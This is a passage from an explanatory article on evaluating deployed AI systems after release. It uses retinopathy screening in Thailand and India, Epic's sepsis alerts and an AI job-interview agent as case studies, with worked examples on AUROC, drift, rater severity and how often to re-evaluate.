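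*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who read every image as a safety measure. Specificity was about 95% for both.

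Sensitivity in the clinics was much the same as on stored photographs. For sight-threatening disease, it was 91.4% in the trial, with a confidence interval of 87.1% to 95.0%. The 2018 figure for stored photographs was 92.7%, well inside that interval. The higher 2018 figure of 97.0% was for moderate or worse retinopathy, so it isn't comparable with the trial result. Someone who looked only at accuracy would therefore have found little to fix.

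In the trial, 31.5% of patients were referred. That figure combines referrals for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how many people travelled because of an ungradable image.

In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment on the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) called the trial's wider benefits, such as better use of staff time and more patients following up on referrals, "implied but unproven". They also pointed out that the Thai programme's ordinary graders are not retina specialists, so a routine service that relied on them for second readings might do worse. A correct referral doesn't help patients if no specialist is available to see them.

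### Quarterly checks in India

Google's partner in India, Aravind Eye Hospitals, has used the system much more widely. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system had screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu.

About once a quarter, the researchers randomly sampled roughly 400 images from all uses of the system. Three US ophthalmologists graded each image, and the researchers kept those with a consensus grade. The results cover 4,537 of Aravind's patients, one image each, from 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023.

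| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | Any sight-threatening disease |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gradable images | 3.7% | 10.1% |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Share of positive results that were correct | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| Patients with the disease but no referral | 0% | 3.7% |

The system graded four severe cases as moderate, which lowered its sensitivity. It still referred those patients, so nobody in the sample with severe retinopathy went without a referral. The sample had only 146 such cases, though, so the true miss rate could be as high as 2.5%, or around 550 people across the programme. The 3.7% in the last column were patients with macular oedema. If the sample is typical, the programme has missed roughly 2,000 of them.

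Dropping images without a consensus probably removed some of the hardest cases and inflated the scores. The results are still good for a system in ordinary use. Brant and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google or its sister company Verily, believe theirs was the first large analysis of this kind for any approved AI device in ophthalmology.

The system rejected 20.9% of the images, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. At least 351 of its 947 rejections, or 37%, were therefore images that specialists could read. The clinics referred patients with an ungradable eye. Counted by image, rejections triggered more than half of all referrals, even after adding every image in which the system found moderate or worse retinopathy or macular oedema. The accuracy figures describe none of those referrals. (The share of patients may be lower, because staff take up to three photographs of each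 eye, and then widen the pupils with drops if none of them is usable.)

Rejection rates and accuracy also depend on each other. The developers set the system's image-quality threshold high to protect the accuracy of its grades, and Brant and colleagues say each institution could in principle choose its own. A stricter threshold can raise the published accuracy while sending more people on unnecessary trips. Older patients are more likely to make those trips, since the system rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% from everyone else.

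Quarterly sampling is meant to detect metric drift, whether from data shift (new cameras or different patients) or from an update to the model. It will reveal a fall in specificity much sooner than a fall in sensitivity. The sample averages about eight severe cases a quarter, so if sensitivity fell from 97% to 85%, the expected number of misses would rise only from about 0.2 to 1.2, too small a change to notice in a single quarter. A fall in specificity from 96% to 90% would raise false alarms from about seven to 19, which would be noticeable immediately. The published scores pool all the quarters, so the average could hide a decline late in the period. To watch for missed disease, the researchers could oversample images that the system graded as moderate or worse, along with older patients and people with long-standing diabetes, and reweight the results.

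Google Research now advertises that patients of its screening partners can get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. But a clinic planning its day would need to know the average wait, including slow uploads and patients who leave without a grade.

### How much credit the fieldwork deserves

The fieldwork accounts for very little of the system's later accuracy. The system was already about as accurate in 2018, and the change to the Thai protocol affected only what happened after the system did not grade an image. That change did not become standard, since the Indian clinics kept referring patients with ungradable images.

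The change may well have spared Thai patients some trips. Suppose specialists there could read 37% of the rejected images, the minimum in the Indian sample. In the example with 210 rejections, they would clear about 70 people without a visit, reducing referrals from 289 to 219, but someone would have to read 210 more images.

Nobody can say whether this happened, because the fieldwork and the trial overlapped and no site kept the old rule for comparison. The researchers could have introduced the new rule at half of the clinics first. If each half had 500 patients and unnecessary referrals were 19% under the old rule and 12% under the new one, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points, or somewhat more after allowing for differences between clinics.

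Another study at some of the trial's sites faced new local obstacles. Bora, Tiwari and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning*, used a different model to decide which patients should come back first. The model's order would have put 90.4% of the patients whose disease progressed in the first half of the queue. In the order patients actually came, 50% of them were in the first half, no better than chance. The largest site, a rural hospital, brought patients in by bus from one area at a time and couldn't easily change the timetable. At the three sites that mostly kept to the model's order, all 15 patients whose disease progressed came in the first half. The researchers excluded a fifth site, partly because it had used an incompatible camera.

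In *AI in the "Real World"*, Okolo (2020) argues that the fieldwork came too late. In her view, the system failed in the clinics because its developers did not understand how nurses and doctors already worked, and nurses and patients could have warned them. Beede and colleagues, who published before this criticism, describe their research as coming "prior to, and alongside" the accuracy trial and before widespread deployment. Patients in the trial had agreed to close observation and medical supervision.

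The two sides partly disagree about what counts as deployment. Google considered the trial a test, but for a patient who lost a day's wages because a photograph was too dark, the system was already in use. Okolo is right that the developers could have found much of this earlier, since lighting, upload speeds and the distance to a specialist don't depend on the AI. They could also have run a shadow evaluation in each clinic to learn the local rejection rate before anyone had to travel. But only live use could show how nurses respond to a rejected image when other patients are waiting.

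### A 2026 proposal for generative health AI

In November 2026, a team mostly from Google proposed a framework for evaluating generative AI in health, such as chatbots that discuss symptoms or tools that summarise medical notes. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, start from the tasks that patients and clinicians most need to get done. They then judge accuracy, safety and usefulness in three phases:

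1. Base model development, before anyone builds a product on the model.
2. Product development, ending in silent trials, pilots or a staged release, with usability testing.
3. Monitoring after deployment, with the findings feeding into the next version.

Each phase combines benchmarks with fixed answers, LLM judges (which the paper calls autoraters) and expert review. Teams set their own passing scores according to the risk. The paper is a proposal and doesn't test whether the combination catches more faults than each method does alone.

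The retinal system went through the second phase in Thailand and the third in India. The 2018 comparison resembles the first phase because it scored the system against fixed answers, but the system performed only one task and wasn't built on a general-purpose model. None of the four evaluations used an LLM judge.

The three core methods all score a model's answers. None involves watching people at work, which is how Beede and colleagues found the problems caused by rejected images. Usability testing appears only in the second phase, although under the framework health systems should also check clinical workflows after deployment. A team that ran the three core methods and did little of the rest could repeat the omission of 2018.

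A health chatbot's advice to see a doctor is the equivalent of a rejected image. One of the framework's safety measures is whether a reply appropriately defers to professionals, and the paper recognises that alarmist answers can do harm. But raters who judge one reply at a time may approve each cautious answer even if the chatbot is sending thousands of healthy people to clinics. Its developers would need to count how often it gives this advice and follow up with some of the users who received it to find out whether they needed the appointment.

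## A hospital sepsis alert under changing conditions

Unnecessary warnings have also been the main complaint about the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts hospital staff to patients who may be developing sepsis. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had tested it thoroughly.

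### A score every 15 minutes

The original model is a logistic regression, a formula that combines weighted facts from a patient's record. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes. The hospital sets a threshold, and a score that reaches it triggers an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms.

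Researchers usually summarise such a model with its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 7, 3 and 1. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

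The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't show how many alerts staff will receive. If all five scores rose by three points, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but at a threshold of 6 the number of alerts would increase from two to four.

### The first large outside test

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

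Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 of those with sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33% and 12% of its flags were correct. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged about 38 stays for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

Much of the gap between the two AUROCs comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients (University of Michigan).

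The original model did even worse in two county emergency departments in Texas. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases and that 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes.

### More alerts from fewer patients

In April 2020, three to four weeks after Michigan admitted its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and in three other health systems.

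| All 24 hospitals | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That explains only part of the change. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the alert rate only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from patients who were sicker than before.

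Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call Michigan's alerts "spurious". They argue that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift as well as data shift. The 24-hospital study can't confirm this because it counted alerts without checking whether they were correct. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts.

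Michigan had good reason to pause the alerts either way, because hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections and nurses had little time to spare. The nurses' reports also revealed a problem that an AUROC could have missed. Simply counting the patients with alerts would have revealed it too, since their share had already reached 15% after two weeks.

### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

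Clinicians had other objections that predated the pandemic or were unrelated to it. Every participant interviewed for *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) ignored Epic's sepsis module. One said that emergency staff who followed it strictly would usually be "three to four hours behind" their own diagnoses.

*End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* gives more specific reasons. Clinicians dismissed an alert when it contradicted their own assessment, interrupted urgent work, or concerned another team's patient. They also dismissed alerts for patients already being evaluated for sepsis. A statistician would count these last alerts as correct, but they give the clinician no new information.

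Overrides are easy to count but hard to interpret. A conference poster from Vizient (2024), a company that works with US hospitals, reports that staff cancelled 50% to 85% of alerts for hospital-acquired sepsis. If only 12% of alerts are correct, as at Michigan, a clinician who judged every alert correctly would dismiss 88% of them.

The important number is how many of the dismissed alerts were correct. Suppose 120 of 1,000 alerts are correct and staff dismiss 850. Staff are filtering well if 10 of the dismissed alerts were correct, but no better than chance if 102 were. The override rate is 85% in both cases, so somebody has to read the patients' records to tell them apart.

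Close study of how people use an alert can also reveal faults that are easy to fix but that the share of correct alerts would not show. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes two such faults in a different sepsis alert, used in a children's intensive care unit. Routine breathing treatments triggered about 15% of the alerts. The system also kept alerting until the nurse filled in a second form correctly, which gave busy nurses a reason to close or skip the alert.

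Adding information to an unpopular alert may achieve little. *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* (2025) describes a short lesson for nurses attached to a sepsis alert. The alert fired more than 30,000 times, but the lesson got 30 views, and patients did not receive antibiotics any sooner.

### Alerts that follow the clinician's suspicion

Evaluators can turn the complaint that alerts come too late into a measurement. A model that appears to predict sepsis may only be detecting that a doctor already suspects it. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who started treatment could raise the patient's score.

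Kamran and colleagues tested this on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions. Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate blood tests, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
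|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the formal criteria. In the last row, a patient with an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient.

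Part of the decline occurs because the model has less information early in a patient's stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they removed predictions made after treatment began. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15 and that of the comparison model by 0.09, so very roughly three fifths of the decline in Epic's model may occur because sepsis is harder to predict before treatment begins.

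The method may also make the model look slightly worse than it is. It used each patient's highest score, and patients who developed sepsis within hours had less time to reach a high score than those who stayed free of sepsis for days. This could help explain an AUROC below 0.5. The alert would still be inadequate, because it caught only a fifth of cases before clinicians acted.

Earlier warnings can also fail to change care. *Tempo* (2025) describes two successive tools at another hospital. The first detected signs of existing sepsis, and clinicians found it redundant because they were already monitoring or treating most of the patients it flagged. The second predicted future sepsis and led to even fewer changes in care, perhaps because the patients still looked stable and the hospital had not specified what to do after an alert.

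### The revised model in 2025 and 2026

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 still used the original. The study evaluated the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, each of which had tuned it. The alert figures below assume that each health system set its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

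| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The original model kept running silently on the same patients, so the comparison was fair. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. The new version was better at every site, though most of its alerts were still false. The thresholds also varied so much that a hospital copying another's setting could get far more or far fewer alerts than expected.

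The last row of the table shows a problem similar to that of the unreadable retinal photographs in Thailand and India. The new model isn't reliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before a blood count was available. If the model would have missed all of them, its sensitivity at Michigan across all sepsis cases would be 42% rather than 60%.

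A second study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), tested the new version at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. Over 198,494 visits, the model's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the study used. One of those definitions is under revision, so the AUROC could soon change even if the model and the patients stay the same.

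The AUROC also depends on which patients are counted. The 0.89 figure includes many people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom were easy to recognise as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A hospital that started or stopped counting short emergency visits would see its AUROC change for no clinical reason.

The new version does much better than the old one before clinicians act. Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Dutta and colleagues report no significant decline before clinicians recognised sepsis, but the score fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed predictions made after the first lactate order, so the new version may still depend partly on clinicians' suspicions.

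Doctors may also want to act well before a patient meets the formal criteria. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the new model. Eight cases are too few to establish a typical gap, but a warning 1.9 hours before a patient meets Sepsis-3 could easily come too late to help.

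A sepsis alert that predicts more accurately doesn't necessarily improve care. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model. But the study compared patients before and after the change and identified them from billing codes, so the odds may have fallen only because the hospital began to record milder cases. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in how soon patients received antibiotics.

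### When treatment hides a correct alert

A useful alert changes the outcomes that evaluators later use to judge it. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 40 of these cases. Forty of the 800 unflagged patients also develop sepsis.

| | If nobody acted on the alerts | After early treatment |
|---|---|---|
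| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 100 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Measured share of alerts that were correct | 50% | 30% |
| Measured sensitivity | 100 of 140, or 71% | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| Unflagged patients who develop sepsis | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |

The model has not changed, but both of its main scores have fallen because it helped. A hospital that didn't understand this might retrain the model or abandon it.

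Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. If P(D | A) is the measured share of flagged patients who develop sepsis, P(A) the share of all patients who are flagged, and CE the model's effect on the overall sepsis rate, then

True share of correct alerts = P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

In the example, preventing 40 cases among 1,000 patients makes CE −0.04, so the true share is 0.30 + 0.04/0.20, or 50%. Nobody can observe the cases that treatment prevented, so evaluators have to estimate the number from how well the treatment works and how much more often staff now use it. The correction worked well in simulations, but it assumes one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model makes a new one every 15 minutes.

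The alert can also raise its own measured accuracy. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if clinicians ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore turn a false alarm into a recorded case if the patient's organs are failing for another reason. If this happened to 20 of the 100 false alarms in the example, the measured share of correct alerts would rise from 30% to 40%. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived. That is somewhat reassuring, but prevented cases and extra recorded cases could have cancelled each other out.

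A model's score can stay stable or rise while its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, but those patients would have benefited most from radiotherapy. Without it they die even sooner, which makes the model's predictions look better.

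A direct solution is to withhold the scores of some randomly chosen patients and see what happens to them. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that hospitals need such data to update a model safely. But this can harm patients. To measure a 50% share of correct alerts to within five percentage points, the hospital in the example would have to withhold about 384 alerts. Half of those patients would develop sepsis, and early treatment could have spared about 77 of them.

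Reading records is slower but doesn't require withholding anything. In the example, 140 flagged patients never developed sepsis. If reviewers found that 60 of them received antibiotics because of the alert, those 60 would include all the prevented cases. Between 60 and 120 of the 200 alerts would then have been correct, or 30% to 60%. That range is wide, but it would show that the 30% figure alone wouldn't prove the model had got worse.

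### Who has to check again

US rules place most duties on the manufacturers of medical devices. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed a manufacturer to agree on a "predetermined change control plan" with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them, so it can make those changes without a new application. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. A plan for a sepsis model could cover yearly retraining. But these plans are voluntary and deal with changes to the software, so they would not in themselves require anyone to notice that a pandemic had changed the patient population.

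In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift. The request created no new duties. In May 2026, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) still urged policymakers to consider requiring vendors to monitor their products after deployment.

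These rules also apply only to software that the FDA regulates as a device. Soon after the 2021 validation, the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reported that Epic's tool had not needed FDA review and that no formal system tracked its safety across hospitals. FDA guidance in 2022 described software that raises a sepsis alarm as a device, but such guidance is not legally binding.

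The European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, must also monitor them and report risks to the provider. But the Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices only from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. For now, manufacturers must follow the EU's existing rules on medical devices, which require them to monitor devices after sale.

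Evidence on how hospitals check their predictive models is limited. In a 2023 survey of US hospitals analysed by Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs*, 61% of those using such models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, which could mean a single check at launch. *From Algorithm to Bedside* asserts that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. Manufacturers rarely plan for it either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

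Published outside evaluations cover few of the hospitals involved. TechTarget describes a review that found 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, including the sepsis model. Those studies covered 34 sites, while the second version of the sepsis model alone runs in 731 hospitals.

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that each hospital have a committee to oversee its AI tools and an easy way for staff to report problems to it. Their checklist of reasons to recheck a tool includes new laboratory tests, software updates, mergers that bring in different patients, and payment rules that change how often doctors record sepsis.

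When one of these changes occurs, a hospital could take a random sample of alerts and have clinicians read each patient's record up to the moment of the alert, then judge whether there was good reason to suspect sepsis. If the reviewers don't see the treatment given afterwards, it can't affect their judgment. They would need about 250 alerts from before the change and 250 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of justified alerts from 25% to 15%. At ten minutes a record, reviewing them would take about 80 hours.

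## An AI job interviewer: changing raters and how long a result stays valid

Comparing sepsis alerts from before and after a change is fair only if the reviewers apply the same standard both times. If a stricter clinician joins in between, the alerts will seem to have got worse. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, found this effect in a company's scores for an AI agent that interviews job applicants. They estimated how much of the change in scores came from the raters and how quickly a score goes out of date.

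The company, micro1, recruits people for remote work such as AI training. Its agent, Zara, speaks with candidates by video call and conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week during the study. From March to August 2026, reviewers watched recordings of 2,611 interviews in 14 batches, about one a fortnight, and filled in a form with three parts:

- A checklist covers nine families of behaviour: conversation structure, interruption handling, latency, speech pacing, coherence, synchronisation of sound and picture, freezes, audio quality and interview outcome. The average share of checks passed gives an index, measured in standard deviations (SD), where one SD is a typical difference between individual interviews.
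- An overall impression runs from 1 to 10.
- A critical-failure flag marks deal-breakers such as a dropped session.

The impression is also a number, but reviewers have no rule for choosing it. This score is the only place on the form where they can react to something the checklist leaves out.

### Separating the raters from the agent

Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in a single batch. Zhang and Esposito treat each score as a sum:

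Score = state of the agent + severity of the rater + noise

Each rater's severity is a constant, negative for anyone stricter than reviewer A, so a batch's average depends on who scored it. In this invented example, the agent improves by 0.4 SD between two batches, and a new reviewer with a severity of −0.8 scores half of the second.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A's average | 0.0 | 0.4 |
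| Reviewer B's average | – | −0.4 |
| Raw average | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average after adding 0.8 to B's scores | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The raw average shows no improvement. But both reviewers scored the same agent in batch 2, so the 0.8 gap between them measures how much stricter B is, and the team can correct for it. If B had replaced A completely, the average would have dropped to −0.4, and the team could not have told whether the agent was worse or B was stricter.

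The real figures were similar. Reviewer B scored 0.79 SD below reviewer A on the same batches. On 10 August, B scored 112 of 260 recordings, which alone lowered the batch average by 0.34 SD. Over the study, the raw index rose by 0.002 SD a month and the adjusted index by 0.102 SD. Someone who saw only the raw averages would have concluded that five months of engineering had barely improved the interviewer.

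A single correction for B would not have been enough. B scored 1.40 SD lower than A on latency, where a reviewer must decide how long a pause is too long, but only 0.13 SD lower on conversation structure. The two agreed about whether the video had frozen. B was more lenient about critical failures, flagging them 2.2 percentage points less often than A in the same batches. A company that applied the same 0.79 correction to every measure could repair the wrong part of the agent.

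The adjustment assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant, but the gap between A and B varied more than chance would explain, from 0.53 to 0.90 SD across nine batches. The same reviewer was harsher in every batch. Reviewer A's scores alone rose by 0.124 SD a month, so the improvement doesn't depend on the correction for B.

One weakness of that check is that the reviewers scored different recordings from each batch. If B tended to receive the harder interviews, he would look stricter than he was, and A's scores would have risen after May because her share had become easier. Zhang and Esposito recommend having two raters score some of the same recordings in every batch, which would rule this out.

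Overlap can't reveal a change the raters share. If A and B both became more lenient over the summer, as criteria drift might cause, the gap between them would stay the same and the agent would seem to improve. Zhang and Esposito have to assume this didn't happen, but re-scoring old recordings would have tested that assumption. If A's repeated scores correlated at 0.6, having her re-score 100 March recordings in August would measure any shift in her standards to within about 0.16 SD, precise enough to tell whether the shift explained the adjusted index's total rise of 0.53 SD.

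### Different paths for different failures

The largest improvement was in conversation structure, where the share of interviews with a fault fell from 63% to 23%. Synchronisation faults fell from 16% to almost zero, and latency faults from 28% to 11%. Four families showed no trend, partly because most already had near-perfect scores. Only the trend in conversation structure remained statistically significant after the strictest correction for testing nine families at once.

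The rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% in August. Between the two batches before a large update on 12 April and the two batches after it, the index rose by 0.20 SD, but the critical failure rate also rose by 4.7 percentage points and the impression score fell by 0.43 SD. With so few batches, this comparison can't establish that the update caused the changes. Still, a company watching only the index could have counted the update as a success while critical failures became more common.

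Some of those failures may have been faults in the recordings. When a candidate lost the connection and rejoined, the software could start a second recording that overwrote the first. A reviewer watching the resulting recording might reasonably have blamed the agent for bad synchronisation or lost data. Synchronisation failures made up 73% of critical failures. The company's records don't show when this bug began.

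### A fall in impressions without a fall on the checklist

The same reviewing system scored a pre-release version of the agent, where engineers tried out changes. In the week of 11 May, its average impression score was 8.5 out of 10. By the week of 29 June the score had fallen to 2.9, and by mid-July it had risen to 6.1.

Zhang and Esposito compared 116 recordings from the four weeks before the decline with 78 from its lowest point. The average impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9, but the checklist index fell only from 0.02 to −0.11 SD. Coherence fell from 1.00 to 0.87, and every other family stayed at 0.92 or above. A team that had dropped the impression question to make its form more objective would have seen almost no sign of the decline.

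This is the study's best evidence for keeping an interpretive item on a numerical form. One reviewer scored nearly all of these recordings, so the decline didn't come from a change of raters. A change in that reviewer's standards could still explain it, but production impressions were flat over the same weeks. If the same reviewer scored those too, a general change in standards would probably have affected them as well.

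Nobody recorded what the reviewer disliked. Engineers were changing how the agent reconnects after a dropped call, and one of their changes added a ten-second delay at the start. But the decline began three weeks before the first of these changes, and the lowest week came after the engineers had withdrawn the one that caused the delay. A comment box might have revealed what the reviewer disliked, or an engineer could have watched ten of the worst recordings with the reviewer. Either could also have led to a new checklist item.

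The production data are less favourable to the impression score. Zhang and Esposito say at one point that it drifted down while the index rose, but elsewhere they call it flat. Their regression gives a rise of 0.034 SD a month with a standard error of 0.033, which is indistinguishable from no change. Either way, the score did not reflect the improvement on the checklist. Reviewers may have come to expect more from the agent, or the improvements on the checklist may have made little difference to the interview as a whole. An impression score like this is more useful for warning of a problem than for measuring gradual progress.

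### How long a reading lasts

After removing the rater effects, Zhang and Esposito estimated how much the agent's state moved from week to week. They excluded movement across the company's three production updates, because the company knows when those happen and can evaluate the agent after each one. The remaining movement had a standard deviation of 0.086 SD a week, with a 95% interval from 0.041 to 0.180.

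If this movement is random, its variance adds up week by week. Let P be the variance of the estimate at the last reading, q the variance added each week, and h the number of weeks since then:

Variance of the forecast = P + qh

Here q is 0.086², or about 0.0074, and P is about 0.003, working back from the published forecasts. The square root of the total gives the uncertainty in SD units. It is 0.13 after two weeks, 0.18 after four and 0.25 after eight. To find when it reaches 0.20, the size of the change across the April update, solve for h:

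h = (0.20² − 0.003) / 0.0074 ≈ 5 weeks

The interval around that answer runs from 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches give only a rough estimate of q.

Five weeks is also a lenient limit, because by then there is about a one-in-three chance that the agent has moved by more than 0.20 SD in either direction. To be 95% sure it hadn't, a company would need to measure again after about one week.

The agent also did not drift steadily. The index moved in a few steps, and the largest, 0.34 SD, came in late May, seven weeks after the last production update. Excluding that step as well reduces the estimated drift to zero, although the upper end of its interval is still 0.151 SD a week. The five-week figure therefore depends heavily on one event, and is better read as a warning that the change log can be badly incomplete than as an estimate of how quickly results become outdated.

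Zhang and Esposito can't say what caused the late-May step. Someone may have changed a setting that the log doesn't cover, or the supplier may have altered the underlying model without changing its name. The mix of candidates was also changing. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and from June more candidates arrived through searches and advertising instead of referrals. A step caused by changes like these would be a data shift, and the agent itself might not have changed.

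### How often to evaluate

More frequent evaluation costs more, but less frequent evaluation leaves the company acting on old information. Zhang and Esposito adapt a rule that engineers have long used to schedule quality checks in factories. Let c be the cost of evaluating one batch, and k the weekly loss for each unit of variance in the company's estimate. If the company evaluates every h weeks, then

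Average weekly cost = c/h + k(P + qh/2)

The average variance added since the last batch is qh/2, because it starts at zero and grows to qh. Lengthening the interval reduces the first term and increases the last. The total is lowest when c/h² = kq/2, which gives

h* = √(2c / (kq))

This version treats P as fixed, which is reasonable when a batch's sampling error is small compared with the drift between batches.

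In an invented example, a batch costs $3,600, and misjudging the agent by 0.20 SD leads to badly chosen repairs that cost $2,400 a week. Dividing $2,400 by 0.20² gives a k of $60,000. With q at 0.0074, the best interval between batches is about four weeks.

| Interval | Evaluation, per week | Loss from drift, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $1,800 | $444 | $2,244 |
| 4 weeks | $900 | $888 | $1,788 |
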